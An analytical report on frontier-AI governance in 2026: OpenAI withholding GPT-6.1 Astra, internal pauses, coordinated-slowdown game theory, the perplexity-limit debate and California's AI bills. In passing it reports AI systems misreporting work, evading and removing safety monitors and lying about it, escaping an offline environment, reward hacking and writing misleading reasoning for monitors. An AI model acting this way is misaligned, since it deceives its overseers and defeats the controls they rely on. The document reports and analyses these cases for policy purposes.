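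The two decisions are still consistent with each other. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that monitors "cannot replace good alignment", and that it wanted later models to behave well enough never to trigger them. Releasing GPT-6.1 would have meant relying more on the monitors to catch a model that behaved worse, shortly after GPT-6 Astra had shown that it could sometimes evade them. Jain didn't give this reason, which is inferred from OpenAI's stated approach to safety.

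OpenAI also gave up less by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra than it would have by withholding GPT-6 Astra. It already had a powerful new model on the market, less than four weeks old, so it gave up an improvement but kept its main product. The decision was still a commercial sacrifice, because OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) had reported that both companies were trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI would delay a profitable product because of how the product behaved in tests, but weaker evidence of what the company would do if a rival were ahead and it had nothing else to sell.

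### What OpenAI stopped in September

OpenAI stopped the public release of GPT-6.1. InfoCity reports that the company still planned to train the base further with reinforcement learning and build other GPT-6 models from it while researchers looked for the causes of the problems. Staff could therefore keep working with a model that OpenAI considered unfit for customers. That makes sense if the purpose is to repair the model, but it exposes the company to whatever the model does during that work.

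Many reports appeared alongside news of a separate pause. On 20 September an internal OpenAI research model, not GPT-6.1, got out of an environment designed to be offline and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed the incident five days later. It stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". According to InfoCity, this pause didn't affect GPT-6.1.

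The incident suggests that OpenAI's monitoring met the promises it had made in August, but that its response and network controls fell short. Mint reports that the monitors alerted staff after 15 minutes, within the 30-minute target. But the run continued for about two and a half hours before the company stopped it, roughly two hours longer than the August procedure seems to allow. OpenAI may have had a reason for the delay, such as classing the alert as less urgent at first. The network controls also failed to contain the model, although OpenAI had said it was designing them so that a single breach would not be enough to reach the internet.

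The September pause seems to have ended. The Chinese site IT之家 put its length at 11 days, and Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that on 18 November OpenAI described its stops in training as temporary. By then, the company had introduced Control Room, a system that lets staff track models' computing tasks and stop them quickly. It is unclear whether this was one of the additional safeguards OpenAI was waiting for. Because the condition for resuming was OpenAI's own confidence, only OpenAI could say whether it had been met.

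| What OpenAI stopped | Duration | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | From July, with a different end for each workload | New security controls for that workload |
| Reinforcement learning for the latest models meant for release | Two weeks after the Hugging Face attack | Safer research environments and wider monitoring |
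| Astra work without the new controls | From 7 August, with a different end for each workload | The controls OpenAI listed that day |
| The largest reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days, according to IT之家 | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September, with no published end date | An unpublished standard for behaviour |

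OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra may turn out to be only a delay. Most early reports said OpenAI had dropped the release, but Inc. Russia's account of the November statement describes a postponement to give developers time to bring the model up to the company's standards.

### Staff who doubt that some models can ever be released

In early September, OpenAI's leaders presented GPT-6 Astra as a step towards artificial general intelligence. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the same progress was adding to a debate inside the company about how far and how fast it could safely go. By late November, the debate had extended to whether some models could be released at all. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and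 Anthropic, and that many employees doubted the most powerful unreleased models could be safely released to the public.

They had two main technical worries. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to earn its reward by cheating, including by evading safety restrictions, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat. The most advanced internal models reportedly hide their reasoning or write misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. GPT-6.1 and GPT-6 Astra had shown milder forms of both problems in OpenAI's published or reported tests.

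Some staff think that researchers can fix the problems and that the companies should hold the models back until they do. Others would keep the models for internal use, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack supports that claim, since it came from models that OpenAI was testing internally.

Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes another option, offering the models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Mathematics suits this approach unusually well. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce proofs for hundreds of problems, and a mathematician can check a proof line by line without trusting whoever wrote it. An agent's report that it has repaired a company's network can't be checked that way. Someone still has to run the model to get the proof, though, and staff who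 fear what it might do while running would want it isolated from everything else.

The remaining group wants the companies to stop training new models. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* quotes a researcher who explained the fear behind this position to Axios. If models become smarter than people, the researcher said, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and many existing safety methods would stop working.

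A hypothetical calculation shows why more testing might not reassure someone who believes this. Suppose an employee thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a safety test passes 95% of safe models but only 10% of dangerous ones. If the model passes, her estimate of the danger falls to about 2.6%. Now suppose she thinks half of dangerous models could recognise the test and behave well enough to pass as often as safe ones. A pass then lowers her estimate only to about 12%. After ten passes it is still about 11%, and more passes won't lower it further, because the remaining doubt is about the models that can recognise the test.

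Whether she would accept an 11% risk depends on how much harm she thinks a dangerous release would do. If a safe release is worth 10 to her, she would refuse whenever she put the harm from a dangerous one above about 80. Someone worried about a bad software product might accept the risk, but someone who fears losing control of AI would put the harm far above 80 and refuse, however many tests the company ran.

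She might reconsider if researchers found a check that a deceptive model couldn't pass by behaving well, such as one that reliably detected deception from the model's internal workings. OpenAI acknowledged in Astra's system card that it needed ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought. An employee who expects such methods soon has reason to support a pause until they arrive. If she doubts that anyone will find them before models become much more capable, her position is closer to that of people who want training to stop.

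Those who think the problem is manageable can cite GPT-6.1, because OpenAI's tests caught the model misreporting its work and the company acted on the result. This is evidence that current tests can detect deception in current models. It doesn't show that the same tests would work on models smarter than their testers, which were the subject of the researcher's warning. It also doesn't show how much deception the tests missed.

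The companies' replies were mostly about their willingness to wait. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and the Anthropic spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. These replies address a further complaint, that executives are out of touch with the risks and might put profit ahead of safety, but not the fear that a company could wait, test carefully, and still approve a dangerous model in good faith.

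Axios's sources were anonymous, and nobody outside the companies can examine the models they described, so it is hard to tell how many staff hold these views or how well founded the views are. Embedded evaluators could help with part of this by asking to see the tests in which models misled their monitors and finding out whether executives had overruled safety staff. An employee who mainly distrusts her managers might accept a release that these evaluators supported, but one who thinks the next model will be able to fool its testers would expect it to fool the evaluators too.

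## Rival AI companies and a slowdown that each makes depend on the others

A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals and is still exposed to whatever their models do. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said the industry needed to "pace the frontier", meaning to control how fast the most capable models improve. By early December the two companies had published data and let in evaluators, but hadn't agreed on a limit.

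### Why neither company slows alone

Suppose two equally advanced companies, A and B, must each decide whether to slow down for a year. The hypothetical payoffs below combine each company's profits with its share of the harm from accidents.

| | B slows | B keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| A keeps going | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

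Both companies prefer slowing together (6 each) to racing (3 each). But if B slows, A gets 8 by continuing and 6 by slowing. If B continues, A gets 3 by continuing and 1 by slowing. A therefore gains 2 by continuing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone doesn't solve it, because A would gain by continuing even if it were certain that B would slow.

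Some executives may fear an accident more than these numbers imply. Suppose racing ahead of a slower rival is worth only 5 to A. A then prefers to slow if B slows, but still loses by slowing alone. If p is the chance that B slows, slowing is worth 1 + 5p to A and continuing is worth 3 + 2p, so A should slow if p is above two-thirds.

More rivals make that harder to reach. If any one of five companies can spoil the slowdown by continuing, A has to count on all four of the others. If each is 90% likely to slow down and they decide independently, the chance that all four do is 0.9^4, or about 66%. That is just too low for A to slow down, so all five companies could keep going even if they all sincerely want a slowdown.

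### When "I will if you will" works

A company that would get 8 by racing ahead also needs a reason not to cheat, and its rival's response can provide one. Suppose that A and B each promise to slow for 12 months as long as the other does, and treat the numbers in the table as monthly payoffs. B gets 72 if it keeps its promise. If it cheats and A notices after k months and speeds up again, B gets

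8k + 3(12 − k) = 36 + 5k

which is more than 72 only if k is above 7.2. A's promise therefore restrains B if A can catch cheating within about seven months. If cheating gave B a lasting lead, worth 5 a month even after A resumed, A would have to catch it within four months. If A could never see what B was doing, B would get 96 by cheating, and the promise would have no effect.

Companies can see each other's releases on the day they happen, but training is much harder to observe. A promise to slow releases if rivals do the same is therefore easier to sustain than a similar promise about training, but it doesn't cover internal use, which is where the Hugging Face attack began.

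Making a slowdown depend on rivals can also make the promise nearly worthless. Anthropic earlier pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches argued that this pledge "never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. A pledge that depended only on companies with comparable models would be harder to dismiss, since fewer companies could release Anthropic from it by refusing to slow down.

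### The coordinated pausing scheme of 2023

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme in which one company's test result would stop work at several. It has five steps:

1. Developers, outside testers or both check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
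3. The developer or a third party notifies the other developers, who take the same measures with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, guards it more closely against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. The developers resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

Participants would also have to keep the weights of frontier models private, because they couldn't restrict access to a model once its weights were public. Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing and which models are "similar". They want the threshold for failing to be high enough that pauses are rare, but not so high that a dangerous model passes.

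After the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its training, but Anthropic didn't think it needed a similar pause. Under the 2023 scheme, Anthropic would have had to pause if its models were similar enough to OpenAI's, and the two companies would probably have disagreed about whether they were.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the first, companies would pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they would agree in advance to pause together. In the third, they would all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any company's model failed the auditor's tests. In the fourth, the law would require both the tests and the pause.

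The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. If two companies agree not to sell a product, customers lose a choice, and a court might object even if the companies' motive was safety. Companies that pause independently, without promising each other anything, run less legal risk, but then none of them can rely on the others to pause. Alaga and Schuett think that sending the notices through a third party could avoid some of the problem. A legal duty to pause would go further, because the companies wouldn't need an agreement.

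Monitoring is also difficult. By default the scheme would depend on goodwill, though companies could protect whistleblowers or let an outsider read documents and interview staff. They could also inspect one another, but the paper cites a survey of 51 experts that found little support for this. In the same survey, 93% thought a company should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities itself. The question did not cover pausing because of a rival's discovery, which is harder to accept.

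### What the employees asked for

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

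The signatories asked for a way to make a joint slowdown possible. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they named no limit or date. People could therefore support having the option without agreeing on whether to use it. One signatory at OpenAI said he was not in favour of stopping. Another, Micah Carroll, thought that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

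OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Amodei signed it along with the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki) and Meta (Shengjia Zhao). According to a count that Zvi quotes, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Zvi noticed that xAI was missing from the list of prominent signatories, which matters if one company can spoil a slowdown.

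Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, thought the letter understated the danger. He doubted that security measures or stronger oversight would do much against machines that could improve themselves. Someone with that view could support a tool for stopping AI development, but would see little value in a slowdown meant to give companies time to improve security.

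### Amodei's three steps and Altman's pledge

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and in his November essay he summarised its three steps. AI companies should accept embedded evaluators with access close to an employee's. Democratic governments and the industry should work together to govern the pace of AI. The United States should seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls.

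Anthropic made its commitment to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Neither Altman nor Amodei promised that his company would slow down if the other did. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that Anthropic's prospectus said the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

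Companies could match each other in admitting outside evaluators more easily than in slowing down, because a company can admit evaluators without giving up its position in the race. Evaluators could still make a later slowdown more credible by checking whether each company was complying with the agreement. They would have to be free to tell the other companies at least whether the company they evaluated was complying. METR's right to publish findings about Anthropic, subject to limited redactions, is a first step toward that.

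By early December, OpenAI was allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators", according to Zvi's *AI #197*. Zvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company had provided the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. A rival could reasonably discount a clean report from evaluators who couldn't see every training run.

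### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

In September, Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs seemed absurd given the stakes, in a statement Willison quotes. On 22 November, he proposed a shared limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and commit not to pass the limit until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI.

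During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Perplexity measures how well it then predicts text it hasn't seen. Testers record the probability p that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. The average of −log p over all the tokens is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions.

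OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the main results. The last column below converts these results to a typical probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation | 37% |
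| 0.91 | GPT-4 could reason usefully in written steps | 40% |
| 0.76 | A later model began answering open problems in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | More new abilities, which OpenAI can't yet name | About 50% |

Small changes in the score have thus come with large changes in ability, and Pachocki says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects AI to help produce a rush of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, while methods for checking a model's behaviour become less reliable. OpenAI already had some evidence that monitors could fail. In October it disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

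Suppose the companies set a limit of 0.70. A company whose best model scored 0.76 could keep improving its pretraining until a model reached 0.70, but would then have to wait for researchers to achieve the agreed milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. He set no first limit or date (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*). He also didn't say how to measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Without those details, a company can't tell how long it might have to wait, and an objector can't tell whether the milestone would be enough.

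### How to check a perplexity limit, and how to evade it

A limit on loss has a practical advantage over a limit on dangerous capabilities because developers can measure loss repeatedly during pretraining. An evaluator could therefore see an unfinished model approaching the limit. If evaluators confirmed the measurements every three months, they could also catch cheating within the four months allowed in the earlier example.

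Comparing models from different companies is harder, because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 9. If one divides the passage into 10 tokens and the other into 12, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. On OpenAI's scale, that gap would look like the difference between GPT-4 and the model that solved open problems in mathematics.

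Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test data and the same way of dividing text into tokens. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Zvi reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested measuring loss per byte of text in future, so that the number of tokens wouldn't matter. The companies would also need a common set of test data, preferably held by someone independent.

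Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists other weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledged. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular task, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. As models approach that score, smaller improvements may bring larger jumps in intelligence, so a limit set slightly too low could allow much more intelligence than intended. Perplexity also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining.

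Anthropic's Jared Kaplan centred his 4 December reply on that last point. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. His main example compares four OpenAI models by loss and by their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* reports this comparison.

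| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so doesn't affect that loss.

Kaplan also warned that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. For example, it might leave most code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later. If the test data were code, as OpenAI's are, this would hurt the score more than the finished model. Companies usually have reason to exaggerate how good their models are, but under a limit they would have reason to understate it. An evaluator would therefore need to see the training data and the finished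 model as well as the score, and to check that the company wasn't training a better model elsewhere.

His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this training and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A badly chosen limit could therefore shift work from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which is riskier.

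Kaplan would also track the abilities of finished models, their skill at evading monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers people worry about, but harder to turn into a single number. He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold from earlier regulatory proposals. A limit on computing power isn't an easy alternative, because one set at that level would have missed those models.

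The two scientists favour different measures, but neither would rely on one alone. Pachocki proposed using perplexity together with other measurements, and Kaplan wants to keep loss but supplement it. OpenAI disclosed commercially sensitive figures on 22 November, and Microsoft followed with a comparable score. Twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve, saying that he was "responding in kind". This reciprocity worked for publishing data because everyone could see who had published, but nobody has yet shown that it works for holding back a model.

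### The case against slowing together

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). His example supports a reasonable argument that if each company can delay a model that isn't ready, a careful company shouldn't have to stop because a rival's model misbehaved. A collective pause would also hold back useful products that had nothing wrong with them.

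The argument is strongest when a company's mistake would hurt the company itself. A faulty product can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits, which gives the company reason to wait. It has less reason to wait when most of the harm would fall on others or when a rival would get the customers. Zhao's signature on the employees' letter doesn't conflict with Zuckerberg's position, because the employees asked for the ability to slow the industry, not for a slowdown.

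Meta and Google both released some models and held back others that autumn. In August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg urged the government to lower barriers for open models, Hindustan Times reported. Under the 2023 scheme, Meta could have published the weights only if Muse Glimmer fell below the frontier. Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro but released version 3.8 of its cheaper Flash line on 2 September. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with access restricted at first. Companies also shelve models for commercial reasons, so the shelving of Gemini 3.5 Pro is weak evidence of caution.

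These decisions left OpenAI and Anthropic with little assurance that others would wait for them. Argon appeared two days after OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing models, so it would be unfair to describe Google and Meta as racing while the other two held back. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models in November. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December.

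President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. His administration treats AI as a race with China, and a slowdown that bound only American companies could let Chinese ones catch up. If American companies were eight months ahead and worked at half speed while their Chinese rivals continued as before, their lead would shrink to five months after six months and disappear after 16.

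The strength of this objection to a slowdown therefore depends on the size of the lead and the length of the slowdown. Amodei rejects a full pause partly for this reason, but he still thinks the United States has room to slow down somewhat, especially if it keeps advanced chips from China. Zvi thinks the American lead gives it even more room. Someone who thinks the lead is only a few weeks could accept their reasoning and still oppose a slowdown.

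Critics also suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competition. A common limit's effect on competition would depend on where it was set. With a limit of 0.70, Microsoft could improve its 0.819 model a long way before it had to stop, and might catch up with a leader that had already stopped at 0.70. But if a leader already sold a model at 0.74 and the companies then set the limit at 0.75, no other company could match that model. Requirements for evaluators and secure computing clusters also favour large companies, which can more easily afford them, and a ban on publishing frontier weights would end some competitors' business model.

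A leading company could answer part of this charge by accepting a limit that weakened its own competitive position. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei has argued that Anthropic did this earlier in the year, when it held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. Anthropic made that estimate itself and chose the delay on its own. Rivals and smaller developers would have more reason to trust a limit set by someone other than the leaders.

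### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers the main American developers, including xAI, which had been absent from the list of prominent signatories to the employees' letter. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the companies committed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop its models.

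The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Each company hires its own auditor, so standards may vary, and an auditor may hesitate to criticise the company that pays it. In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Clayton could press a company that fell behind, but the Accord gives him no penalty to impose.

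As of early December, the deadlines for hiring auditors (the end of the year) and for minimum internal controls (31 January 2027) had not passed. Outsiders would need the auditors' findings, or at least the standard the auditors applied, to judge the controls.

The Accord could also give the companies somewhere to negotiate a limit. Zvi reports that Altman noted the signatories' agreement to establish safety standards and best practices, and proposed discussing perplexity as part of that work. If the auditors used the same tests and could report the results to every signatory, the arrangement would resemble the single-auditor version of coordinated pausing. The companies would still have to agree on what result should make them all stop, and get legal advice on whether antitrust law allowed such an agreement.

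## Laws on frontier AI: how conditions won or failed to win opponents

The White House Accord binds only the companies that signed it, whereas a law would also bind a developer that wanted to keep racing. But the law's sponsors must persuade or outvote enough opponents to pass it. California's attempts to pass such a law in 2024 and 2025 are unusually easy to follow, because Anthropic listed its conditions in one letter and reported in another which had been met.

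### SB 1047 and Anthropic's terms

State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. In the July 2024 version, the developer's tests also had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model wouldn't cause a catastrophe, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would review developers' annual certification reports, the California Senate Judiciary Committee explained. The state could sue for large penalties even if nobody had been harmed.

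Supporters thought these demands were modest. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it had no licensing regime.

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed, and might support it if the legislature made only some. Anthropic mainly objected that the state would enforce standards for safety plans before anyone knew which practices worked. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities in it when first applying it to a product. Anthropic wanted the law to require developers to publish a safety plan and to punish them for lying about it, but to let them decide what the plan contained. Under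 its proposal, a court could count a poor plan against the developer if the plan had contributed to a catastrophe.

The state would thus check whether companies kept their promises. The companies would judge whether those promises were good enough, and after a disaster, the courts would too.

Fear of a lawsuit is a weak incentive when the harm is larger than the company. If leaving out a safeguard adds a 1% chance of a $500 billion catastrophe, the expected harm is $5 billion. But a company worth $20 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $200 million, and it has a financial reason to spend up to $200 million on prevention and no more. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, makes the same objection to relying on liability, since insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for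 the harm afterwards. In 2024, Anthropic worried that officials who acted beforehand might require the wrong precautions.

The legislature amended the bill in mid-August, and Wiener said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported.

| What Anthropic asked for | What the amended bill did |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but moved some of its powers to another state agency |
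| Before any harm, enforce only against missing plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Narrowed enforcement, but let the attorney general seek court orders under any part of the bill |
| Make the quality of the plan count when a court decides liability | Did so |
| Drop identity checks on large customers of cloud computing | Kept them |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident | Kept a short deadline |
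| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | Kept them broad |

Anthropic (2024) described the bill as about halfway between the original and the version it had wanted, in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom dated 21 August and signed by Amodei. The company now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It still worried about the mandatory audits, because a state agency could set binding requirements for the auditors.

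Anthropic had changed its position mainly because the amendments took power away from the state. In its letter, it also complained that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether companies followed their safety plans. It wanted the state to check that companies were honest, but was wary of letting officials judge whether a plan was sufficient.

### The opponents who stayed opposed

On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that California's law would slow innovation and drive away engineers, and that only federal rules would keep the country ahead of China, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*. Wiener replied that the letter failed to "criticise a single provision", as The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation* reports.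 His complaint was fair. The amendments couldn't win OpenAI over because they changed the bill's provisions, while OpenAI objected to its being a state law. Anthropic accepted that federal rules might be better in theory but doubted that Congress would act in time, and by late November 2026 Congress still hadn't passed any.

ThePrint reported that Google and Meta also had concerns, and that Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development. Before the August amendments, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had predicted that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the American lead. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments added flexibility and clarity, but like OpenAI, they had an objection that detailed amendments couldn't fix. They still saw substantial problems in the bill's "underlying construct".

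Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, arguing in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Anthropic had considered this focus a benefit because it largely exempted smaller companies. Extending the bill to small models would have addressed Newsom's objection but increased opposition from startups and their investors, who already thought the bill went too far.

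Newsom's point looks stronger now. The bill's other threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, and Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not reach it.

### What SB 53 dropped and kept

After the veto, a working group of academics and industry experts that Newsom had convened recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It dropped the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement, mandatory audits and general duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe. It kept the requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents, the penalties for false statements and the protection for whistleblowers. Developers have 15 days to report most incidents, the period Anthropic had asked for in 2024.

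Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed and praised it for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. But the law does little to verify what companies disclose. Outsiders can compare a company's plan with its reports, and an employee can report a lie, but the law doesn't require an independent audit. Better verification therefore can't explain why Anthropic fully supported SB 53 after only half supporting the earlier bill, which had more checks.

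Newsom's change of position is harder to explain. Like SB 1047, SB 53 applies only to developers of very large models, and its heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so his stated objection to SB 1047 also applies to the law he signed. He may have trusted a process he had set up, but SB 53's lighter duties probably mattered more than his veto message suggests.

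### Audits, and a regulator that can act

Two more states then passed frontier AI laws with Anthropic's support. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on disclosure much as SB 53 does but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits. California passed further laws in 2026, on AI auditors.

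An annual audit can show whether a company kept the promises in its safety plan, but it comes too late to affect most releases. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so an annual auditor might have to look back over six or more models. The audit still gives a company a reason to keep its promises if the auditor can see the evidence and a bad report has consequences.

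The *Great American AI Act*, a federal discussion draft of June 2026, would have required more frequent audits, with higher penalties for failing them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), licensed auditors would visit every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a violation that lasted 30 days could cost $30 million. SB 53 caps the fine for a single violation at $1 million.

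In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two technology trade groups backed the draft, while the union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen were among those that attacked its limits on state law. The stronger audits did not win over these critics, because they did not want to lose the state laws.

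Neither the three state laws nor the European Union's AI Act requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. But since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU or order its withdrawal. It is unclear whether the Commission has used these powers on a frontier model yet. Their effect on companies will depend partly on whether companies expect the Commission to use them.

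### From disclosure to a power to block

By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for government powers like those it had resisted two years earlier. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed mandatory outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Under his proposal, the government could block a release if the tests showed unacceptable risks.

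Amodei explained that in 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have required useless work and missed the real risks. Anthropic had seen this with its own policy, where unimportant requirements could take up 95% of compliance effort. He changed his position because Mythos Preview's hacking ability had since convinced him that the risks were real, not because a bill had added new safeguards. The change also fits Anthropic's 2024 letter, which said that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years.

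In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law with five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
4. A significantly more capable model could not help improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
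5. A company could not train or deploy models beyond set levels of capability until its safeguards had improved to match.

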